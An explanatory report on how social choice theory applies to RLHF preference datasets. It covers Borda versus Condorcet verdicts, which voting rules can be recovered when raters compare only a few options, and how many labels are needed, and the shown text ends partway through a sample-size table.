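# Social choice guarantees when raters are sampled and each compares few pairs

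## In what sense is a preference dataset an election?

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its standard object is an election, in which voters submit ballots and a fixed procedure turns them into a winner, a ranking of the options, or a lottery that draws a winner at random. A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements of the form "this option is better than that one". Companies that build large language models collect such judgements on pairs of model responses and use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards the responses people prefer. Websites that rank language models also collect them.

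In a preference dataset, as in an election, people disagree and some procedure settles the disagreement. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, count RLHF among the machine-learning systems that implicitly carry out a voting rule, even where the designers meant to stay neutral about voting rules. But the theorems of voting theory don't apply directly to preference data, because they assume complete ballots from every voter. The people who build a preference dataset ask only some of the voters, and ask each of them about a few pairs.

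### The complete election

Call the people whose preferences the outcome ought to reflect the *population*. In a classical election each of them ranks all the options from best to worst. The *profile* is the share of voters who hold each possible ranking, and a *voting rule* is a function that takes any profile and returns a winner, a ranking or a lottery over the options. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a profile as the full list of ballots, voter by voter. Shares are enough for any rule that ignores who cast which ballot.)

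A small profile will serve as the running example. There are three options, a, b and c. Of the population, 55% rank a over b over c, and 45% rank b over c over a. The *win rate* of one option against another is the share of people who prefer it, and the *win-rate matrix* collects these shares for all pairs:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.45 | – | 1.00 |
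| c | 0.45 | 0.00 | – |

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each other option in a one-on-one comparison. Option a is the Condorcet winner here because it beats each rival 55 to 45.

The *Borda rule* ranks options by their average win rate against the others. It is usually defined by having each voter give an option one point for every option ranked below it, which amounts to counting pairwise wins. The averages are 0.55 for a, 0.725 for b and 0.225 for c, so the Borda winner is b. Four more rules will be used later. *Plurality* selects the option that most voters rank first. *Copeland's rule* selects the option that beats the most others by majority. *Maximin* selects the option whose lowest win rate against any other option is highest. *Maximal lotteries*, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984, selects a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. If one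 option is drawn from this lottery and another from any other lottery, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second.

| Rule | a | b | c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (average win rate) | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | b |
| Plurality (share of first places) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | a |
| Copeland (majority wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| Maximin (worst win rate) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | a |
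| Maximal lotteries (probability) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |

The maximal lotteries rule selects a Condorcet winner with probability 1 when one exists, but there may not be one. For example, if three groups of equal size hold the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, each option loses to another by two to one, and the rule selects each with probability 1/3.

People have long disagreed about whether a or b *should* win. Condorcet counted how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and Borda added up the margins. A majority prefers a to b, which is a strong point in favour of a. But 45% of the population put a last, and nobody puts b last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate as unsettled. For sampled data, the difference between the two answers matters more than which is right, because a procedure that converges on one will miss the other however many labels it has.

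Voting theorists compare rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Anonymity* requires that the outcome stay the same if voters swap ballots. *Neutrality* requires that if two options trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the outcome. *Unanimity*, also known as the Pareto principle, requires that if every voter ranks x above y, then y not win (or, for rules that return a ranking, that y come below x). *Condorcet consistency* requires that the rule select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. *Reinforcement*, which is unrelated to reinforcement learning, requires that if two separate groups of voters both choose an option, the merged group choose it too.

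The word "consistency" has different meanings in voting theory and statistics. Many voting theorists use it for reinforcement, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) uses "population-consistency" for the same idea, alongside Condorcet-consistency, composition-consistency and cloning-consistency. Statisticians call an estimate *statistically consistent* if it converges to its population value as the data grow. A rule can be statistically consistent and still violate reinforcement. Copeland's rule is an example. As randomly drawn voters supply more and more labels on every pair, its output converges to the population's Copeland winner, barring exact ties, but it violates reinforcement, as do all ordinary Condorcet-consistent rules. Maximal lotteries avoids this violation only because it returns probabilities, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) explains.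 In this report, "reinforcement" always means the axiom below, and "statistical consistency" means convergence to the population value.

### What a preference dataset changes

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set the two problems side by side and find four differences.

An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas the options in RLHF are all possible responses to all possible prompts, and raters see only a tiny sample of them. A voter ranks every candidate, but a rater compares only a few pairs. The raters may not resemble the general population, and nothing guarantees which raters see which options. An election has to produce a winner, while RLHF requires a score for every response, including those nobody has compared. Voting theorists judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies or by how much welfare is lost by choosing its winner, whereas machine-learning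 researchers usually judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts new comparisons.

A reward model that predicts held-out labels as well as any model could has learned the raters' win rates, but we still have to decide what to do with a 55–45 split. Dai and Fleisig also distinguish between generalising from observed preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate preferences that conflict. In their view, RLHF research had worked almost entirely on generalisation.

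They also restate some axioms for reward models. In their version of unanimity, if every person in the population gains more than some margin from x than from y, the model must score x above y by more than that margin, whether or not any rater compared the two. Their version of Condorcet consistency departs further from the original, because it requires the model to follow the *average* difference in people's rewards rather than the majority preference. If 55% of people like x better by one unit and 45% like y better by three, the majority prefers x even though y has the higher average reward. A claim that RLHF does or does not satisfy "Condorcet consistency" could therefore refer to either version. From here on, this report uses the term in its majority sense.

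In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) assume that every voter ranks every candidate response. They note that real datasets contain pairwise comparisons instead, and regard the assumption as a convenience for exposition. This is reasonable for rules that depend only on the win-rate matrix, provided someone can estimate the whole matrix. Other rules, such as plurality, need information that separate pairs may not contain.

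### The reward model as a voting rule

RLHF usually has three stages, and the second is the only one that could be an election. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes these stages for statisticians. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good example responses. Second, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that assigns a number to any response. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

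The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952. Each option x has a reward r(x), and the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify reward differences and nothing more. Write n(x,y) for the number of labels on a pair, a *label* being one rater's answer to one comparison, and w(x,y) for the share of those labels that prefer x. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that maximise the log-likelihood

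L(r) = Σ n(x,y) · [ w(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + w(y,x) · log σ(r(y) − r(x)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs.

The Bradley–Terry formula suits a setting where each option has one true quality that raters perceive with some noise, rather than one where raters disagree about which option is better. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards could produce the win rates in the running example. Option a beats b by 55 to 45, which would require r(a) > r(b), but b does far better than a against c, which would require r(b) > r(a). The fitting procedure still returns rewards, and their order settles how the options rank despite the disagreement.

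Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which verdict it is. With unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function free to give each option any number, the fitted rewards rank the options exactly as the Borda rule does. Their result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels without being an input to the reward model. The identity of the rater is the obvious case. (Their Borda average also counts each option's comparison with itself, as half a win. This moves the scores but never the order.)

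The proof is short, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a version that needs only calculus. Let all pairs have equally many labels. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each r(x) is zero, which gives

Σ w(x,y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), summing over all y other than x.

The left side is x's total win rate, which is its Borda score before averaging. The right side is the total win rate that the fitted model predicts for x. Suppose r(x) is greater than r(z). The model then predicts a higher win rate for x than for z against any third option, and it predicts that x beats z more than half the time. The right side is therefore larger for x than for z, so the left side is too, and x has the higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, equal rewards imply equal scores, so ranking by reward and ranking by Borda score give the same order.

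In the running example, with the reward of a set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for b and −0.99 for c. The model therefore ranks b first and predicts that b beats a 63% of the time, but b actually beats a only 45% of the time. More labels would not fix this, because the calculation already uses the exact population win rates.

The theorem depends on each of its conditions, including the equal number of labels per pair. If raters compare a with b and a with c but never b with c, then a gets the highest reward, because the data no longer contain b's perfect record against c. Solving the same equations with unequal counts shows that b comes first if the pair b–c receives more than an eighth as many labels as each of the other pairs, and a comes first if it receives fewer. The population and the win rates are the same in both cases, and only the number of labels per pair differs.

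The result also depends on how flexible the reward function is. Ge and colleagues study reward functions that are linear in the features of a response, and show that the Bradley–Terry fit can rank y above x even when every voter prefers x, which Borda count never does. A neural reward model is far more flexible than a linear function of fixed features, but it cannot assign a separate number to every response. So "RLHF is Borda count" is a good first description of what happens to disagreement in the data, but it is not a guarantee about a particular trained model.

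### From the population to the outcome

Several steps separate the population's preferences from the output of a rule. Someone recruits a *rater pool*, the people who give labels, and a person or model produces the options. The collectors assign pairs of options to raters, the raters answer, and a rule turns the answers into an outcome. Each step can introduce errors, and only some of these errors shrink as the data grow.

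Recruiting raters can introduce two kinds of error, sampling error and selection bias. If the pool is a random sample of the population, the only error is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters. When 100 random members of the example population each compare a with b, the observed win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Because a's true win rate is only 5 points above 50%, b comes out ahead in about 13 of 100 such samples. With 10,000 raters, the standard error is half a point. Selection bias arises if, for example, recruiters reach the smaller group more easily. If that group makes up 60% of the pool, a's observed win rate against b converges to 40%, and more labels from that pool make the wrong answer look more certain.

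An election takes its options as given, but they can change the result. In the running example, removing c changes the Borda winner from b to a, although nobody in the population ranks c above b. In an RLHF dataset, a language model typically writes the options, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) shows how narrow they can be. It compares the choices of 15,000 people surveyed in five countries with the responses of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and survival values. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, and in 60–80% of cases a set of four sampled responses contained no traditional response, or none expressing survival values. Raters cannot reveal a preference for a response they never see,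 so adding raters does not help. Asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values did help.

Assigning pairs at random, independently of the rater, adds only chance error, though uneven counts across pairs can still move a Bradley–Terry fit, as the one-eighth threshold shows. Assignment that depends on the rater's preferences is worse, because the win rate on a pair then describes only the people who saw it. This happens in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and 21 language models, where all responses after the first turn come from the model the rater preferred in the first turn. Later responses from a widely disliked model are therefore seen mostly by people who like it.

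Raters also make labelling mistakes. If each label has the same probability e of being reversed, a true win rate w becomes ½ + (1 − 2e)(w − ½) on average. With e at 10%, a's 55% against b becomes 54%, and b's 100% against c becomes 90%. Collecting more data does not remove this shrinkage towards one half, but the shrinkage doesn't reverse any majority or, when all pairs count equally, change the Borda order. Systematic biases, such as the liking for long or flattering text that Dai and Fleisig mention, are more damaging because they push every label they affect in the same direction.

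Finally, the rule acts on a finite table of labels, so chance alone can reorder its output. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assuming that all voters follow one Bradley–Terry model, so that unlimited data would give one correct ranking. A company that enters identical copies of its language model gets a separate random draw of votes for each copy and keeps the one that scores highest. In an earlier experiment that they cite, researchers entered identical copies on Arena, a public site where users vote between the outputs of two anonymous models, and one copy finished several places above the other. The advantage from entering copies disappears as the number of votes per pair grows, whereas the mismatch between a Bradley–Terry fit and a divided population remains at any sample size.

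These steps give every axiom two readings. A *data-level guarantee* holds relative to the labels collected, and a *population-level guarantee* holds relative to the preferences of everyone in the population. Suppose a dataset contains only one label comparing a with b, and it comes from one of the 45% who prefer b. Support for b is then unanimous in the data, so a rule that ranks b above a respects both unanimity and majority at the data level, even though that ranking goes against the majority of the population.

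### How many voters each election has

Datasets differ widely in how close they come to a complete election. Zhang and colleagues give figures for PRISM, their own Community Alignment dataset, and HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the figures for MultiPref. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI collected from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI reported in 2025 that each participant in the underlying study reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts.

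| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | about 1,470 on average | 1 per prompt |
| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | 1 per prompt |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 184 on average | 4 per pair |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| CoVal | about 1,000 | 5 to 20 rankings of four responses | about 17 per prompt |

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt is a separate election with its own candidates. HH holds 169,352 comparisons with one rater per prompt, so each election has a single voter and cannot show disagreement. Disagreement becomes visible only when a reward model pools prompts that it treats as similar, and that pooling depends on the model as much as on the voters. The released HH data also do not show which rater gave which label, so nobody can combine a rater's labels into even a partial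 ballot.

Arena is at the other extreme. Its candidates are language models, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, so its votes form one large election. Hays and colleagues report tens to hundreds of votes per pair of models. The contests were also close when they wrote, with the top model beating the 20th-ranked model 58% of the time.

MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 response pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Four labels are too few to identify a narrow majority reliably. If a population splits 55–45 on a pair and four random members label it, most of the labels match the majority's preference 39% of the time, the labels tie 37% of the time, and most match the minority's preference 24% of the time. The experiments in *ResponseRank* train on only one of the four labels for each pair, chosen at random, to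 imitate how developers typically collect RLHF data.

In Community Alignment, raters pick the best of four responses, which is a plurality ballot on four candidates and leaves the order of the other three unknown. CoVal is closest to a textbook election. Its participants rank all four responses to a prompt, so we can compute any of the rules above for each of its 986 prompts. But each prompt has only about 17 voters. If the population splits 55–45 on a pair, a random group of 17 will favor the response the minority prefers about one time in three.

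## Which voting rules can be recovered when each rater sees only a few options?

CoVal's participants rank every response to a prompt, but most raters compare only two of many options. To isolate the effect of this restriction, suppose that the rater pool matches the population, raters make no mistakes, and their number is unlimited, but each ranks at most t of the m options. If nobody can determine a rule's winner under these conditions, nobody can determine it from a real dataset of the same form, however large.

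In *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) study this setting, motivated by platforms such as Polis, where people vote on each other's statements and nobody has time to read them all. In their model, a collector picks any set of up to t options and learns the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of that set. The collector can ask about any number of sets and can use earlier answers to choose later sets.

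### Different populations, identical labels

Two profiles are *t-indistinguishable* if they give the same shares of rankings on every set of at most t options. For t = 2, this means that they have the same win-rate matrix. The smallest interesting case has three options and two populations:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | half a > b > c, half c > b > a | half b > a > c, half c > a > b |
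| Every win rate | 50% | 50% |
| First places for a | 50% | 0% |
| First places for b | 0% | 50% |
| First places for c | 50% | 50% |

Even with unlimited pairwise labels, a collector could not tell whether a is the favourite of half the population or of nobody. The collector could still name a plurality winner, because c ties for first place in both populations. In other cases, pairwise labels do not identify a plurality winner. Suppose half the population ranks one option, x, first, the other half ranks it last, and each half is evenly split on the order of the other two. Every win rate is again 50%, but x has 50% of the first places and the others have 25% each. The labels would be the same whether x is a, b or c. Any procedure therefore names each option with the same probability in all three cases, so in at least one case it names the plurality winner with probability at most 1/3.

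The same construction works with more options. If half of the population ranks x first, half ranks it last, and the other options are in random order, every pair still splits evenly. With ten options, x has 50% of the first places and each rival has under 6%, so a very large lead in first places can be invisible in pairwise labels.

Some win-rate matrices do determine the plurality winner. In the running example, everyone prefers b to c, which leaves only three possible rankings: a > b > c, b > a > c and b > c > a. Since 55% prefer a to b and 55% prefer a to c, nobody can hold the second ranking, so the profile must be the original 55–45 split and a is the plurality winner. More generally, the share of people who rank an option first is at least 1 minus the sum of the shares who prefer each of its rivals to it. For example, an option that beats each of its two rivals by 80 to 20 has at least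 60% of the first places. The impossibility results in this section are about the worst case and may not apply to lopsided elections.

### Why longer ballots do not rescue plurality

Asking raters to rank three options can reveal a polarising option, because it comes first or last but never in the middle. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no t below m is enough to recover the plurality winner. Even if raters rank all but one of the options, every procedure, including those that use randomness, has some population in which it finds the plurality winner with probability at most 1/m, which is no better than picking an option at random.

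Their proof rests on a population in which a and b always sit next to each other. To draw a voter from it:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the other m − 2 options to decide whether it goes above or below the pair a, b.
2. Put the options above the pair in random order, and do the same for those below.
3. If the number of options above the pair is even, rank a over b. If it is odd, rank b over a.

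With four options, a quarter of the voters rank a first and b second. Half of the voters rank either c or d first, followed by b, then a, then the remaining option. The last quarter rank c and d in the top two places, in either order, followed by a, then b. So a has 25% of the first places, and b has none.

Swapping a and b on every ballot produces a mirror image of this population. A question that leaves out a or b gets the same distribution of answers from both populations, because a and b are always adjacent. A question that includes both must leave out some other option, say d. The coin toss for d is equally likely to have put it above or below the pair, and its position determines whether the number of options above the pair is even or odd. Therefore, whatever the rest of the answer, a is ranked above b exactly half of the time in both populations. The two populations can be distinguished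 only by asking voters to rank all the options.

To extend the argument from two populations to the 1/m bound, Halpern and colleagues assign the roles of a, b and the rest to the actual options in every possible way and mix the results, which makes all rankings equally common. Then they pick an option x and swap a and b in the parts of the mixture where x plays the role of b. The swap cannot be detected from incomplete ballots, but it gives x the most first places. Since x can be any option, this produces m populations with different plurality winners but identical answers to every permitted question. With three options, the construction gives the polarising populations described above.

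The theorem applies to every t from 1 to m − 1, but its practical importance varies across that range. When raters each rank nine of ten options, the hidden winner in this construction leads by only 0.04 percentage points of first-place rankings. A lead that small is hard to detect from any sample, so the theorem gives little reason to distrust nine-option ballots in practice. By contrast, the polarising population, which pairwise labels cannot detect, has a lead of 44 points.

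*Single transferable vote* (STV), often called instant-runoff voting when there is one winner, fails in the same way. It eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers that option's voters to their next choice, and repeats until one option is left. Halpern and colleagues prove this failure by arranging the options in a circle. Nearly all voters rank some option first and its neighbour in the circle last, so the options have almost equal numbers of first places. A small remaining group, built with the parity trick, determines which option is eliminated first. That option's voters rank its neighbour last, so the neighbour gains nothing from the transfer and is eliminated next, and the eliminations continue round the circle. The final winner therefore depends on a difference that incomplete ballots cannot reveal, and the best possible guarantee is again 1/m.

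These results depend on how many options each rater considers, not how many they list. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, also study ballots on which voters consider all the options but list only their few favourites. Such a ballot with only one option listed is an ordinary plurality ballot. The best-of-four choices in Community Alignment count as plurality ballots only if the election is among those four responses. If the four represent a larger pool, the choices do not show which response in the pool the most raters would rank first.

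### The scoring rules that survive

Plurality is a *positional scoring rule*. Such a rule gives an option s₁ points for each voter who ranks it first, s₂ points for each who ranks it second, and so on, and the option with the most points wins. Plurality uses the points (1, 0, ..., 0) and Borda uses (m − 1, m − 2, ..., 0). *Veto*, which selects the option that the fewest voters rank last, uses (1, ..., 1, 0). Adding a constant to all the points or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the winner.

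Some of these rules do work with limited ballots. Suppose the collector asks about every set of t options and counts how often option x comes k-th. A voter who ranks x in position j overall will rank it k-th within a set exactly when the set contains k − 1 of the j − 1 options above x and t − k of the m − j options below it. The number of such sets is

α^k_j = C(j − 1, k − 1) · C(m − j, t − k),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The count is therefore x's total score under the rule with points α^k = (α^k_1, ..., α^k_m). By adding the counts for k = 1, ..., t with any weights, the collector obtains the score under any weighted sum of these t vectors, a set that mathematicians call their *span*.

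Bentert and Skowron proved this positive half for a slightly different design, in which each voter ranks one random set of options. Their estimated scores are right on average, with a sampling error that depends on the number of voters. Halpern and colleagues added the converse, that for any scoring rule whose points lie outside the span, no procedure that uses sets of t options can guarantee the right winner with probability above 1/m.

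With four options and raters who rank three, the formula gives

α¹ = (3, 1, 0, 0), α² = (0, 2, 2, 0), α³ = (0, 0, 1, 3).

A scoring rule is a weighted sum of these vectors exactly when its points satisfy s₁ − 3s₂ + 3s₃ − s₄ = 0. The table applies this test to five rules.

| Rule | Points | s₁ − 3s₂ + 3s₃ − s₄ | Smallest t that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Most often best of three | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
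| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One point for each of the top two | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 |

The test can be interpreted using the four-option parity population, where 25% of voters rank a first and 75% rank it third, while 75% rank b second and 25% rank it fourth. The gap between a's score and b's score is therefore ¼(s₁ − 3s₂ + 3s₃ − s₄). Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the gap without changing the answer to any question about three options. If the gap is not zero, the rule therefore depends on information that the raters' answers don't contain.

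For general m and t, the converse follows by counting dimensions. Halpern and colleagues build the parity population on t + 1 of the options and insert it at different heights among the others, which they keep in a fixed order. This gives m − t independent tests like the one above. The points of a rule form a vector with m entries, so the vectors that satisfy all the tests form a space of only t dimensions, which α¹, ..., α^t already span.

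The formula for α^k_j is a polynomial in j of degree t − 1, so when each rater ranks t options, the scoring rules that can be recovered are exactly those whose points follow a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in the position. For t = 3, the points may lie on a parabola. For t = 2, they must lie on a straight line. A line that slopes downwards gives Borda, one that slopes upwards gives Borda in reverse, and a flat one gives the useless rule that scores every option the same. Borda is therefore the only sensible positional scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise labels in general.

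Showing each rater more options brings the computable rules closer to plurality. The rule that selects the option most often ranked top among the t shown gives points proportional to C(m − j, t − 1) to the option a rater would rank j-th out of all m. With ten options, a second place is worth two-thirds as much as a first place when raters see sets of four, and one-ninth as much when they see sets of nine. Best-of-four choices from a larger pool therefore combine how often people rank an option first with how often they rank it near the top, and the weighting depends on how many options each rater saw.

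### Rules that need only the win-rate matrix

Many voting rules don't assign points to positions. *Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, 2016) sorts rules by the information they need, using a classification Peter Fishburn introduced in 1977. Copeland's rule needs only the winner of each pairwise majority contest. Borda, maximin and maximal lotteries also need the size of each majority, and so does *Kemeny's rule*, which selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. All of these can be computed at t = 2 if the data cover every pair.

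Kemeny's rule can be computed from pairwise win rates, without whole ballots. It picks the ranking that agrees with voters on the most pairs on average, and that average is the sum of the win rates of higher options over lower ones. In the running example, a > b > c scores 0.55 + 0.55 + 1.00 = 2.10, b > a > c scores 2.00 and b > c > a scores 1.90, so Kemeny's rule puts a first. However, Fischer and colleagues report that finding the best ranking is NP-hard even with four voters, which means that no known method is fast on all large sets of options.

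Pairwise data therefore rule out plurality and STV but leave many other rules available. They don't settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because both answers can be computed from the full matrix of pairwise win probabilities. Without further assumptions, pairwise labels can reveal nothing beyond this matrix. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise treats comparison data as encoding the probability that each response beats each other response to a given prompt, whatever process produced the labels.

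A win rate can itself stand for quite different states of opinion. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, allow people to have no preference on a pair, and assume that such people toss a fair coin when an interface forces them to choose. Let μ be the share who prefer a minus the share who prefer b, on average over occasions. Let α be the share of responses that are really "no preference", and let τ be the variance between people in their average answer. Anonymous labels on the pair determine μ, but leave open every combination with

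α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

In the running example, a's 55% against b gives μ = 0.1. That fits the population described, in which 55% always prefer a and 45% always prefer b. It also fits a population in which 10% prefer a and the other 90% don't care, and one in which every person picks a 55% of the time. Borda, Copeland and the other matrix rules return the same outcome for all three, so computing them doesn't require knowing which population is the real one. But a developer might want to personalise the model for a split population and ask a better question of an indifferent one. Letting raters abstain would reveal the indifferent group, and asking the same person twice would help separate settled disagreement from wavering.

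*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights β differ from person to person. This assumption does not make up for the missing information if each person labels only one pair, because even infinitely many such labels cannot reveal how the weights are distributed. For example, if half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every pair splits 50–50 whatever β is. But if each person picks a favourite from three responses, the distribution of weights is identifiable, given enough variation in the features.

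This is compatible with the result that no t below m is enough for plurality, even though a full distribution of preferences would determine the plurality winner, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Halpern and colleagues allow any mixture of rankings, including the artificial parity population. Chidambaram and colleagues allow only preferences that follow from a weighted sum of features, with random noise of a particular form (the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three or more options). Under that restriction, at most one distribution fits the data, so their conclusion is only as reliable as the model. Even when the model is wrong, asking raters to choose among three options takes little extra effort and can reveal polarisation that pairwise comparisons miss.

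### How many pairs the data must cover

So far we have assumed that the collector could ask about every set of options. Real datasets leave many pairs out, which affects some voting rules much more than others. If the running example had no labels comparing b with c, we would still know that a is the Condorcet winner, because a wins both of its contests. We would not know the Borda winner, which is b if b's win rate against c is above 65%, c if it is below 35%, and a in between. The two known win rates are compatible with all of these values. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a first only because it predicts 50% for the missing win rate.

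With more options, a collector can find a Condorcet winner, or show that there isn't one, in two stages. They first run a knockout tournament, in which the majority's choice from each pair goes through to the next round. A Condorcet winner cannot lose a round, so the survivor is the only possible one. They then compare the survivor with every option it has not yet met. The whole procedure takes at most

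2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2

pairs, where ⌊log₂ m⌋ is the base-2 logarithm of m rounded down. For 20 options, that is 34 of the 190 pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues published the result in 1997, and Procaccia (2008), in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*, rediscovered it. No procedure can do better in the worst case.

A collector can safely skip pairs only by choosing later pairs based on earlier results. If the list of pairs is fixed in advance, as it is for most preference datasets, leaving out even one is unsafe. If x and y each beat every other option but raters never compare them with each other, the data can't show which of the two is the Condorcet winner.

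Copeland's rule is more demanding, even for a collector who adapts. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, proves that finding all the Copeland winners requires comparing every pair in the worst case. His example arranges an odd number of options in a circle, with each one beating the half of the others that follow it. All options tie, but reversing any one contest would remove its former winner from the tie, so the collector has to check every contest. Dey also shows that fewer pairs are enough if the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options that all beat every option outside the group, stays small as options are added. For m options, the number of pairs needed then grows roughly like m log m, while the full set of pairs grows like m². A field with a few clear leaders therefore needs far fewer pairs than one with cycles running through all of it.

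Borda has the same worst case as Copeland. Suppose every pair in the data splits 50–50 and only the pair x and y is missing. The Borda winner is then whichever of the two people prefer, which the data can't show. Halpern and colleagues extend this argument to all positional scoring rules. If a rule needs sets of at least t* options, a procedure that is always right must cover every set of t* options in the worst case. For Borda, t* is 2. A rater who ranks four options covers six pairs at once, so covering all 190 pairs of 20 options takes at least 32 questions. The computable rules that need triples require covering all 1,140 triples of those options.

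These hard cases are near-ties. With 20 options, a single missing pair can move an option's average win rate by at most 1/19, or about five percentage points, so it cannot change the Borda winner when the leader is well ahead. But a sparse dataset lacks many pairs at once. In RLHF, no dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the reward model has to predict the rest.

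Randomness in the choice of pairs or in the final answer helps only a little. If the data cover a share δ of the pairs, Halpern and colleagues show that no procedure can guarantee the Borda winner with a probability above the smaller of δ + 1/m and δ + (1 − δ)/2. With 20 options and half of the pairs, that is 55%. The true limit may be lower still, and they work it out exactly only for three options:

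| Pairs covered, out of three | General upper bound | Best guarantee possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the worst case, then, asking about one pair out of three does no better than a blind guess. With two pairs, a simple procedure reaches the limit of 1/2. The collector picks an option at random, asks about both of its pairs, and learns its average win rate. If the average is above 50%, the collector selects that option, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. In the worst case, two options are above 50%. The collector is then right if the first pick is the true winner, wrong if it is the runner-up, and right half of the time if it is the third option, for an overall probability of 1/2. To show that no procedure does better, Halpern and colleagues build populations from Fibonacci numbers, chosen so that the sizes of the known majorities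 don't help predict the missing one.

Procedures can approach the single-pair guarantee of 1/3 from above. Suppose the collector picks one of the three pairs at random, then selects one of its two options, each with a probability equal to its win rate against the other. Each option's chance of selection is then proportional to its Borda score. In the running example, this selects b 48% of the time, a 37% and c 15%. The Borda winner always has the best chance, but that chance is barely more than 1/3 when the three scores are nearly equal.

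## How many raters and labels are needed to recover a rule's winner?

Borda, maximin and Copeland's rule depend only on the win-rate matrix, so unlimited labels on every pair would reveal their winners. The sample size needed in practice depends on the rule, how close the election is, and how much each rater reveals. Complete rankings are the easiest case and provide a baseline for judging how much larger the sample must be when each rater gives only one label.

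### The margin of victory

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, consider a population of n voters who rank m options. A collector draws voters at random, learns each one's full ranking, and applies the voting rule to the sample. They ask how many rankings the collector needs to name the population's winner with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without a further assumption, the collector needs every vote, because a sample that misses a single deciding vote may give the wrong answer. Bhattacharyya and Dey therefore assume a *margin of victory* of at least ε, which means that changing the winner requires changing at least a share ε of the votes.

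The margin depends on the rule as well as the population. In the running example (55% a > b > c, 45% b > c > a), a wins under plurality, Copeland and maximin. The margin under all three rules is 5%, because moving 5% of the population from a > b > c to b > a > c ties a and b. Under Borda, b wins and the margin is 8.75%, because 8.75% of the population must switch from b > c > a to a > c > b to produce a tie with a.

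Sampling saves little or nothing when an election's margin is very small. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a theorem by Lirong Xia about n voters whose rankings are drawn independently from one distribution. Under most common rules, the number of votes that would change the winner is, with high probability, proportional to either n or √n. In the second case, the margin ε is about 1/√n, so the required sample, which grows like 1/ε², is of the same order as the whole population.

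### Complete rankings from a random sample

*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) gives explicit constants for these bounds. The last column shows the bounds with these constants for ten options, a margin of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Rule | Rankings that are enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (9/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) | 1,660 |
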